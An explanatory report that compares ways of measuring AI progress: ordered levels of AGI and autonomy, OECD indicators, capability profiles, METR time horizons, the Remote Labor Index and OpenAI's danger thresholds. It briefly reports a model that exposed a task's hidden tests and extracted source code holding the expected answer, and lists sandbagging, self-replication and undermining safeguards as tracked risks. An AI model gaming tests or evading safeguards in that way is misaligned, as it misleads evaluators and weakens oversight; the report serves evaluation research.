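Morris and colleagues had a practical reason for rating a system's potential. If a definition of AGI required a system to have replaced some share of workers, a company that held its system back for legal or ethical reasons would not have AGI, whatever the system could do. Rating potential also lets testers check for dangerous abilities in a sealed environment, before anyone outside can use them.

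A scale of levels still leaves a choice about whose results to rate. "Levels of AGI" rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but says it may be only Competent in practice, since most users can't write the prompts that produce its best results. The paper also recommends that benchmarks approximate performance in real use. A buyer needs to know what results ordinary users get, while someone worried about misuse needs to know what skilled users can get.

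A separate scale of autonomy describes how people use a system. For each mode of use, it lists which systems would probably make that use work and what new risks it would bring.

| Mode of use | Who does what | Systems likely to make it work | Example of a new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None needed | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates the chores | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills |
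| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | People trust it too much |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | People treat it as a person |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, while a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | AI acts on its own | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence | AI pursues the wrong goals |

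In the paper's word, more capable systems "unlock" further modes of use, but people do not have to adopt them. A driving examiner needs to see the candidate drive, even if the car could drive itself. A hospital might let a model draft letters on its own but use it only as a consultant on drug doses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel go further and argue that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless people contain the system's effects, limit its abilities and align it robustly with their aims.

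"Unlock" is a little misleading, because a company can sell a fully autonomous agent at any level of ability. The third column contains predictions about which modes will work. Anyone who wants the scale to restrain deployment has to add a rule, such as one that widens a system's permissions in steps as it proves reliable.

A higher level can reduce some risks while increasing others. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to reduce the risk of botched tasks, a problem with weaker systems, but to increase the risk of economic disruption. They expect most of the extreme risks, such as a system deceiving its operators, to appear at Virtuoso and above. A higher level therefore calls for different precautions, and some of the old ones may become unnecessary. They say they have not worked out a full list of risks for each level, and they suggest linking their levels to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels,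 which attach specific protections to dangerous abilities.

### What driving levels measure

Morris and colleagues took the idea of levels partly from cars. SAE International, an engineering association, publishes a standard called J3016 that defines six levels of driving automation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted it into their own scale of AI autonomy, summarise it like this:

- Level 0: the driver does everything.
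- Level 1: the car has a single automated system that assists the driver.
- Level 2: the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged.
- Level 3: the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over.
- Level 4: the car handles all the driving under specific conditions, and nobody needs to intervene.
- Level 5: the car handles all the driving under all conditions.

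These levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 system may work on most roads in a country, while a Level 4 taxi works only in parts of a few cities. The taxi gets the higher number because nobody inside has to watch the road.

People can get hurt if they take the level number or the product's name as a grade of skill. For years Tesla sold a Level 2 system, which depends on the driver to watch the road, as "Full Self-Driving", before adding "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024. A driver who believed the original name might have stopped watching.

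People can make the same mistake with AI, since a system can act alone without being very capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving taxi above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but below it on generality. They also rate "efficacy", meaning how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. The same model can score very differently on efficacy once somebody connects it to new tools.

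### Other ladders

Anyone who designs an ordered scale of AI capability has to decide what makes one level higher than another. Morris and colleagues ranked systems by comparing them with people. Others have ranked them by the kind of work they do, the problems that remain unsolved, or a set of numerical scores.

#### OpenAI's five stages

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that in July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff five levels it planned to use to track its progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. According to the business news site PYMNTS, which drew on Bloomberg's account, a reasoner solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate, an agent can spend several days acting for a user, an innovator can develop new ideas, and a system at the top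 level can do the work of a whole organization. At the time, OpenAI put itself at Level 1 and believed it was approaching Level 2.

The names are easy to remember, but a higher level does not necessarily require the abilities of the levels below it. A system could spend a week chasing unpaid invoices without being able to solve any doctoral-level problems, and it is unclear whether that would make it Level 3 or Level 1. The meaning of "agent" has also changed. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's newer description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". This description does not mention working for several days, so a product could fit it and still fall short of OpenAI's own Level 3.

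Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale. The question was fair because OpenAI's founding mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity.

#### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They consist of nine five-level scales for abilities such as language, vision, creativity and handling objects. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. Experts ordered the advances in between by how hard they expected each to be for AI.

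About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists worked on the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Where no formal tests existed, as for much of social interaction, OECD staff used whatever evidence they could find and filled the gaps with expert judgement.

As of November 2024, the experts rated AI at Level 3 for language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory, and at Level 2 for the other five. The OECD acknowledges that the ratings cluster in the middle partly because the experts put achievements in the lower levels and unsolved problems in the upper ones. If the experts had designed the scales in 2015, the same systems would probably have scored higher.

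The ratings describe the best available AI of any kind, so no single system has to have earned them all. Creativity gets a 3 because of AlphaZero's surprising strategies in board games, while language models typically get a 2. A 2 can also reflect narrow scope rather than weak performance, as with logistics planning software, which is superhuman at its job but gets Level 2 for problem solving.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares these levels with what different occupations require. It finds AI closest to the requirements of routine administrative work and furthest from those of jobs that need judgement in context and responsibility for complex decisions. These comparisons need some care because one step on the vision scale may not equal one step on the language scale.

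#### A ladder with numerical gates

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tried to remove judgement from the assignment of levels. (The astronomer Kardashev ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use.) The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including autonomy, generality, planning, memory and self-revision, and sets a minimum on most of them for each level. Level 3, "Baby AGI", requires at least 0.7 for planning and 0.5 for generality, while Level 4, "Full AGI", requires at least 0.9 for both.

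Some conditions require testers to watch a system over time. To reach Level 2, the system must improve itself in at least one area for seven days in a row. It must also keep at least 80% of its original overall score for a week while testers change the software around it, with no human repairs.

This is much more definite than "can aid in invention", but human choices are still in there. Each score starts as a raw result *r*, which the tester converts using a low reference point *L* and a high one *U*:

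*x* = (*r* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

Results below *L* score 0, and results above *U* score 1. Suppose a system's raw planning result is 0.60 and *L* is 0.20. If the tester sets *U* at 0.80, the score is 0.67 and the system fails the Level 3 gate. If *U* is 0.75, the score is 0.73 and the system passes. Chojecki asks testers to publish both reference points and hold them fixed for a set period. This prevents unannounced changes but doesn't determine where the points should be set.

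The conditions also embody a particular idea of AGI. Chojecki requires self-improvement from Level 2 upward, so a system that matched top professionals at everything but never modified itself could not get past Level 1. The overall index has a similar effect. It is a weighted geometric mean:

*C* = (*x*₁<sup>*w*₁</sup> × *x*₂<sup>*w*₂</sup> × … × *x*₁₀<sup>*w*₁₀</sup>)<sup>1/*W*</sup>

Here each *w* is the weight of one axis and *W* is the sum of the weights. Multiplying the scores penalises lopsided systems, as Chojecki intended, but it also makes the whole index zero if any weighted axis is zero. Every Level 1 system has a zero for self-revision by definition, so poor and excellent ones alike score zero on the index. Chojecki illustrated the scale with synthetic experiments, so its behaviour on real systems is not yet known.

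With so many scales in use, a level number means little without the name of its scale. "Level 4" could mean performance at the 99th percentile, a mode of use in which AI leads and a person guides, AI that invents things, or full AGI.

### Trying to place a current chatbot

Suppose testers want to place a leading chatbot of late 2026 on Morris and colleagues' table. They choose ten tasks and compare the chatbot with adults who have the relevant skill. The scores below are invented to show how the rules work, but their mix of very high and quite low results is realistic.

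| Task | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 99 |
| Writing a program to a clear specification | 95 |
| Medical exam questions | 95 |
| Summarising a long report | 92 |
| Translating a contract | 90 |
| Writing a short story | 70 |
| Planning a week of deliveries | 55 |
| Reading a cluttered floor plan | 45 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 40 |
| Learning a new client's habits over a month | 20 |

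The chatbot reaches the 50th percentile on seven tasks and the 90th on five. If "most" means more than half, it is Competent and just misses Expert. But Morris and colleagues are inconsistent about "most". They say that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough, and soon afterwards that the required share will probably be very high, though short of 100%. If the testers require nine tasks out of ten, the chatbot drops to Emerging.

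The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the testers replace the floor plan with legal exam questions and the chatbot scores 95 on those, it reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks and becomes an Expert under the more-than-half rule.

The rating also depends on the comparison group. The table specifies "skilled adults", which for translating contracts could mean anyone fluent in both languages or only professional legal translators. If the chatbot falls to the 40th percentile against professional translators, and to the 30th against published authors for the short story, it reaches the 50th percentile on only five tasks, exactly half, so it is again rated Emerging. The testers must also decide whether the people may use tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that this may depend on the task, and would compare a self-driving car with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology,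 since that is the real alternative.

A requirement to pass particular tasks could override this count. "Levels of AGI" treats metacognitive abilities as prerequisites for generality but leaves open whether a system must pass specific metacognitive tasks. If it must, the chatbot's trouble learning a client's habits keeps it out of the Competent level, regardless of its mathematics score.

Testers who pick short, self-contained written tasks will probably rate a leading 2026 chatbot Competent or higher, while those who pick month-long jobs that require learning may well rate it lower. Testers should therefore publish their tasks and comparison group along with the level. Morris and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that developers document a model's mixture of performance levels.

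### Objections and replies

The chatbot example supports the complaint that ordered levels multiply the problem of a single threshold. Five levels above zero need five boundaries, and each can have borderline cases. The OECD's experts found that language models were right at the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 for language. They chose Level 3 because the models had most of the abilities described there, despite poor analytical reasoning and a tendency to produce false information. Elsewhere the OECD says a level requires all aspects of an ability, and under that stricter rule the models would have been rated Level 2.

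A defender of levels can reply that they make mistakes less serious. If a government adds precautions in five steps and misjudges one boundary, it has slightly too few protections or slightly too many. With a single threshold, the same misjudgement could leave it with none. This is a good reply as long as each level triggers some action. If a company changes its behaviour only at the Expert level, it is in effect using a single threshold.

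Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues grade performance finely but still sort generality into two columns. In their view generality comes in degrees, and a forecast of a system's effects needs to say how general it is. They propose five degrees above zero:

- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game.
- G.2: a group of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: several areas that use different mental abilities, such as language and logic.
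- G.4: the majority of areas of human mental work.
- G.5: every human cognitive task in every area.

This separates AlphaGo (G.1) from a Waymo taxi (G.2), both of which Morris and colleagues would count as narrow, but it helps less with chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and the considerably stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same degree, G.3, and the step up to G.4 depends on counting a "majority" of areas that nobody has listed. Generality is also hard to grade by itself, because a tester has to decide how well a system must do a task before the task counts. For example, a chatbot that writes bad poetry in forty languages would be graded as very general only if the standard for poetry were low.

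A more serious problem is that Morris and colleagues published the levels without the tests needed to assign them. They left the tests out deliberately because they thought choosing the tasks required people from many organisations and disciplines. They describe a "living" benchmark to which testers would keep adding tasks. Google DeepMind returned to the question of measurement in 2026 with a cognitive framework. Until tests for the levels exist, a developer can assign its own level, as OpenAI did in 2024. Even with such tests, the top level may be hard to assess. The OECD criticises its definition, "outperforms 100% of humans", as too abstract to measure in practice.

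Capability levels are useful in discussion even when no tests are specified, because people who use them have to say whether they are comparing a system with an average professional or with the best in the world. But without specified tests they are a poor basis for a rule, because a company that wants to avoid triggering the rule can choose tasks on which its system scores low.

Finally, ordered levels suggest that systems will reach them in order. This is true by definition for the Levels of AGI, since a system at the 90th percentile on most tasks is also above the 50th on most tasks. A new model could still jump from Emerging to Expert in a single release, and Morris and colleagues expect progress between levels to be uneven. Levels that rank different kinds of achievement need not be reached in order. SAE noted in its 2014 summary of the driving levels that they implied no particular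 order of market introduction. Waymo opened driverless Level 4 taxis to the public in Arizona in 2020, a year before Honda released the first Level 3 car in Japan.

One level can also contain very different systems. On the OECD's scale for social interaction, both language models and Sony's robot dog AIBO were at Level 2 in 2024. The language models had strong social memory but no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but was much worse at solving problems. Such differences can matter for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Another system might acquire the two abilities in the opposite order, and for a while both systems could be at the same level.

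## The case for capability profiles and continuous measures

A capability profile gives a system separate scores for memory, problem solving and other abilities. It would distinguish the language models from the robot dog that shared Level 2 with them on the OECD's scale for social interaction. People who favour profiles think ability is too uneven for any overall grade, whether "AGI" or "Level 3". Most of them also want continuous scores, so that a tester can report how much a model has improved without having to declare that it has reached a threshold.

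Mental abilities tend to go together in people. Someone who does well on a vocabulary test will probably be better than average at arithmetic, so an employer can learn a lot from a single exam result. The same inference fails for AI. In one assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that one underlying factor accounts for much of the difference between models. A newer model is usually better than its predecessor at nearly everything, but it can still be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. A single grade is therefore more useful for ranking models than for deciding which human jobs they can do.

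### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind set out a way to build such profiles in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology and neuroscience to divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- Perception: taking in images, sound and text.
- Generation: producing text, speech or actions.
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest.
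- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: storing information and retrieving it later.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
- Metacognition: monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several building blocks. Some of the divisions are subtle. For example, Burnell and colleagues count it as a failure of learning if a system can recall old facts but cannot take in a correction, and as a failure of memory if it takes in the correction but loses it a week later.

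Testers then give the system a broad set of tasks. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. The tasks should be private, because correct answers prove little if the system saw them in training. An independent organisation should audit the tasks and the results. Testers should also vary the difficulty and format. Otherwise a system might score well only because it is good at multiple choice, for example.

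Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. For each faculty, testers calculate the percentage of these people the system beats. The ten percentages, with error margins, make up the profile.

A system might outperform 99% of the people sampled at reasoning but only 30% at learning. Burnell and colleagues would expect it to struggle in at least some real situations because it falls below the median on one faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions, since no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

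These percentages use a different comparison group from those in "Levels of AGI", although the two papers share several authors. Morris and colleagues compared systems with adults who have the relevant skill. Most people in a representative sample have never studied law, so a model could beat 95% of them on legal knowledge and still know less than an ordinary solicitor.

Tools also complicate testing. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use.

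The profiles in their paper are hypothetical. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google had launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data scientists, to help fill the gaps.

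### An AGI score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) have already used a similar framework to score real models. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. Its ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities according to which test results rise and fall together. Each domain is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

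| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The questions are often easy for people. To test memory storage, a tester might ask the system to summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand and use better tests as they appear.

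The 30-point rise in total score from GPT-4 to GPT-5 over two years is a poor basis for forecasting, as the profile shows. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing, and OpenAI could make that gain only once. None came from storing memories, retrieving them accurately or working faster. Several stronger models have followed GPT-5, so its scores, which date from late 2025, don't describe current AI.

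Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills from the total score, and they do not offer it as a predictor of which jobs AI will automate.

### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR introduced its measure of task length, the "time horizon", in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the model typically finishes several times faster.

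METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. It gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and people check suspicious runs for cheating.
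3. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It does the same at 80%.

The curve in step 3 can be written as:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is four hours and *β* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks under two and a half minutes. So the model has a horizon of four hours, one hour or a couple of minutes, depending on the success rate required.

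A company that wants a model to pay invoices unsupervised probably cares most about its 99% time horizon, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed 99% of the time. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may not succeed half the time on each task. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats one such task every day may therefore see GPT-5 succeed every time or fail every time.

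#### Recent values

Estimated time horizons have grown quickly, and their error bars have widened. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier, was about five hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the specific number literally but still thought the January forecast was too conservative.

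In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours and with cheating counted as failure. The model had sometimes exposed a task's hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the estimate above 270 hours, so this one scoring decision can change the result more than twentyfold.

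The doubling time of the best models' horizon is more stable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly sevenfold in a year, or between fivefold and elevenfold across the interval. A developer can use such a rate to decide how early to act before a model reaches a dangerous level.

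### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

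A yes-or-no answer to whether AI "can do freelance work" would not have shown that change. The answer was arguably no at both dates, since even the best agent fell short on more than half the projects. A client would have to check all the work in either case, which may well be worthwhile when an agent succeeds four times in ten but almost certainly isn't when it succeeds once in forty.

The index also applies a threshold to each project. The work counts only if it is as good as the professional's, so an agent that came close on every project would score zero. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% may therefore come from small improvements in agents that were already nearly good enough.

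### Turning a profile into one number

People comparing two capability profiles will be tempted to combine each profile's measures into a single score, and the method they use can determine which system scores higher.

Suppose a travel agency that sells flights, hotels, car hire and visa advice is choosing between two AI systems. The first handles 90% of flight, hotel and car requests correctly but only 10% of visa requests. The second handles 70% of requests correctly in each category.

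| Summary | Uneven system | Even system | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 70 | If each customer wants one service, and all four are equally popular, what share of requests will go well? |
| Geometric mean | About 52 | 70 | If every customer wants a whole trip, which system will get more trips right? |
| Minimum | 10 | 70 | How badly could customers fare on the weakest service? |
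| Maximum | 90 | 70 | How good is the system at its best? |

To get the geometric mean, the agency multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. This suits whole trips because one mistake spoils the result, which is also why small error rates ruined the 20-step tasks. If mistakes are independent, the uneven system gets all four parts right for 7% of customers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and the even system for 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

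The lowest score in a capability profile matters most if one kind of failure is much worse than the others. A customer with the wrong hotel can find another, but one with the wrong visa may not get into the country. The highest score is often more relevant to misuse, since a criminal will use a model for whatever it does best.

The agency's best option is to buy the uneven system and have an employee handle visas. If the employee makes no mistakes, 73% of trips go well, compared with 34% under the same arrangement with the even system. The agency can work this out only from the separate scores, not from any summary in the table.

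Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean of the domain scores. If they had used the geometric mean or the minimum, GPT-5 would have scored zero instead of 57, because it scored zero on memory. The choice affects only how far away AGI appears to be, not which systems meet their definition of it, because under all three methods a system scores 100 only if it has full marks in every domain.

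### Objections and replies

#### The tests run out

Continuous measures need tasks that the best models still fail, and these run out as developers release better models. When a model completes nearly everything, testers have few failures to estimate its limit from, which is why the upper ends of METR's error bars are so high. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. In its February progress report, METR described even the larger set as nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

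METR has since added much longer tasks. In the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is expense, since one attempt at a 100-hour task takes an expert two and a half working weeks and METR needs several attempts to get a decent average.

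This objection is a weak reason to prefer levels or a single threshold, because they require tests too. A saturated test is at least easy to notice on a continuous scale, where scores bunch up near the top.

#### The units are not equal

A more basic complaint is that nobody has a proper unit of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" require an interval scale, and that no existing measure of AI capability is one.

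Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results behind METR's time horizons, covering 26 AIs on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

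This rules out some uses of the measure but not others. For planning, a company may need only the task lengths. If it wants to know whether models can take on its week-long projects, it needs tests on week-long projects more than it needs a universal unit of intelligence.

#### People vary

Every comparison with people depends on which people testers choose and how hard those people try. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how uncertainty in the human times could affect METR's time horizons. A consistent error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

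The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible exception. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the doubling time could also be wrong. With that reservation, the trend deserves more confidence than any single value.

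#### Weights are value choices

Weighting every domain equally is still a judgement about what matters. Hendrycks and colleagues give speech recognition four points and planning one within their domains. A company that wants an agent to run a building project would probably reverse those weights. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 to 32.

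Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists developed the underlying theory of human abilities without intending to judge AI, while the weights, the adaptation of the tests to machines and the decision about who certifies the result came later. Those later choices need to be disclosed even if the theory is sound. The simplest remedy is to publish all the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights.

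#### Real work is messier than the tests

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check, but most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and knowledge built up over years. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which may be far less than an experienced colleague could do.

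The distinction gets lost when people share the chart. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a common subtext of their posts is that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimated METR-style horizons for the companies' models from their scores on an index of other benchmarks. At 80% reliability, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from extrapolating beyond the tasks METR had tested, but a factor of 33 is hard to explain entirely that way.

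METR's November update includes work that calls for judgement, partly to find out how far AI can automate AI research, a question METR also examines in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

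People who favour profiles see this as a reason to add a column for judgement and keep measuring. That is a good reply, although filling the column will be expensive because experts have to read and score the work themselves.

#### A profile does not make the decision

A hospital that learns a model is at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 40th for metacognition still doesn't know whether to let it answer patients' questions. Burnell and colleagues expect each of the faculties they profile to matter for real work, but they acknowledge that researchers haven't yet shown how a weakness in one affects performance at that work. They regard tests of the actual workflow as essential before deployment, and would use the profile mainly to explain failures and guide improvements.

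A profile of abilities also leaves out what a system tends to do. A model that can refuse a dangerous request may still comply, and one that can follow a hospital's rules may take a shortcut. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies "propensities" and want separate tests for them.

Even with all those results, the hospital would have to decide how many wrong answers it can accept and what to do if the model exceeds that number. A developer faces the same problem with dangerous abilities. It can track a model's skill in biology to a tenth of a percentage point, but unless it has said in advance at what score it will strengthen safeguards, it can watch the score rise indefinitely without acting.

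## The case for thresholds tied to specific dangers

A developer doesn't need a theory of general intelligence to decide in advance when it will strengthen its safeguards. It can base the decision on a narrower question, such as whether a model can help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. If the model can, certain safeguards have to be working before release. Being better than most lawyers at law would not trigger this requirement.

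Much of what the general scales measure is irrelevant to whether a model is dangerous in a specific way. A model could cross a biological threshold even if it cannot remember yesterday's conversation, while a system that runs a hotel chain by itself might never come near one. Whether a model has crossed such a threshold is also easier to investigate than whether it is AGI, because the question concerns a specific task, kind of user and harm.

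Many leading developers have adopted this approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share.

### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the approach in detail. It is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023.

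OpenAI begins by deciding which dangers to watch. It "tracks" an ability only if the resulting risk passes five tests, which it based partly on Meta's policy:

- Plausible: someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: testers can build evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
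- Net new: nobody could do the same thing, on that scale or that cheaply, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

Three areas pass: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI.

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version but decided that it did not fit the new criteria, and now deals with it through rules on use, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products. It put nuclear and radiological weapons on a second list of "research categories", because nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how a model might help with nuclear weapons. That list also includes acting for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, surviving and replicating without human help, and undermining safeguards.

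A danger that nobody can measure therefore gets research but no threshold, however bad it might be. This is defensible, since a threshold that nobody can test is not much use. But it means OpenAI's tracked categories are the dangers it can measure, which may not be the worst ones.

#### Two thresholds for each danger

Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent.

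| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a biological threat with no human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
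| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI requires different safeguards for different thresholds. A model that reaches High for biology needs protection against theft and, before release, against misuse. One that reaches High for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it widely in-house. One that reaches High for self-improvement needs only protection against theft. At Critical, a model also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI has not yet specified any that would be good enough, so its rule for now is to "halt further development".

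The biological threshold also sets a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before, each release might add only a little help. As in the paradox of the heap, a long series of releases could then take a novice from no help to expert coaching without any of them counting as a meaningful increase. Comparing every model with the 2021 tools captures the accumulated increase.

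For self-improvement, OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached Critical. The early sign is an AI agent that is better than any human research scientist. The late sign is a model that produces an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Because the late sign could be confirmed only after those months of very fast progress, a safeguard that depended on it would arrive late.

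#### From a test score to a decision

The steps from testing to release go like this:

1. Testers run automated evaluations on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.
2. They compare the scores with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that the company has fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical.
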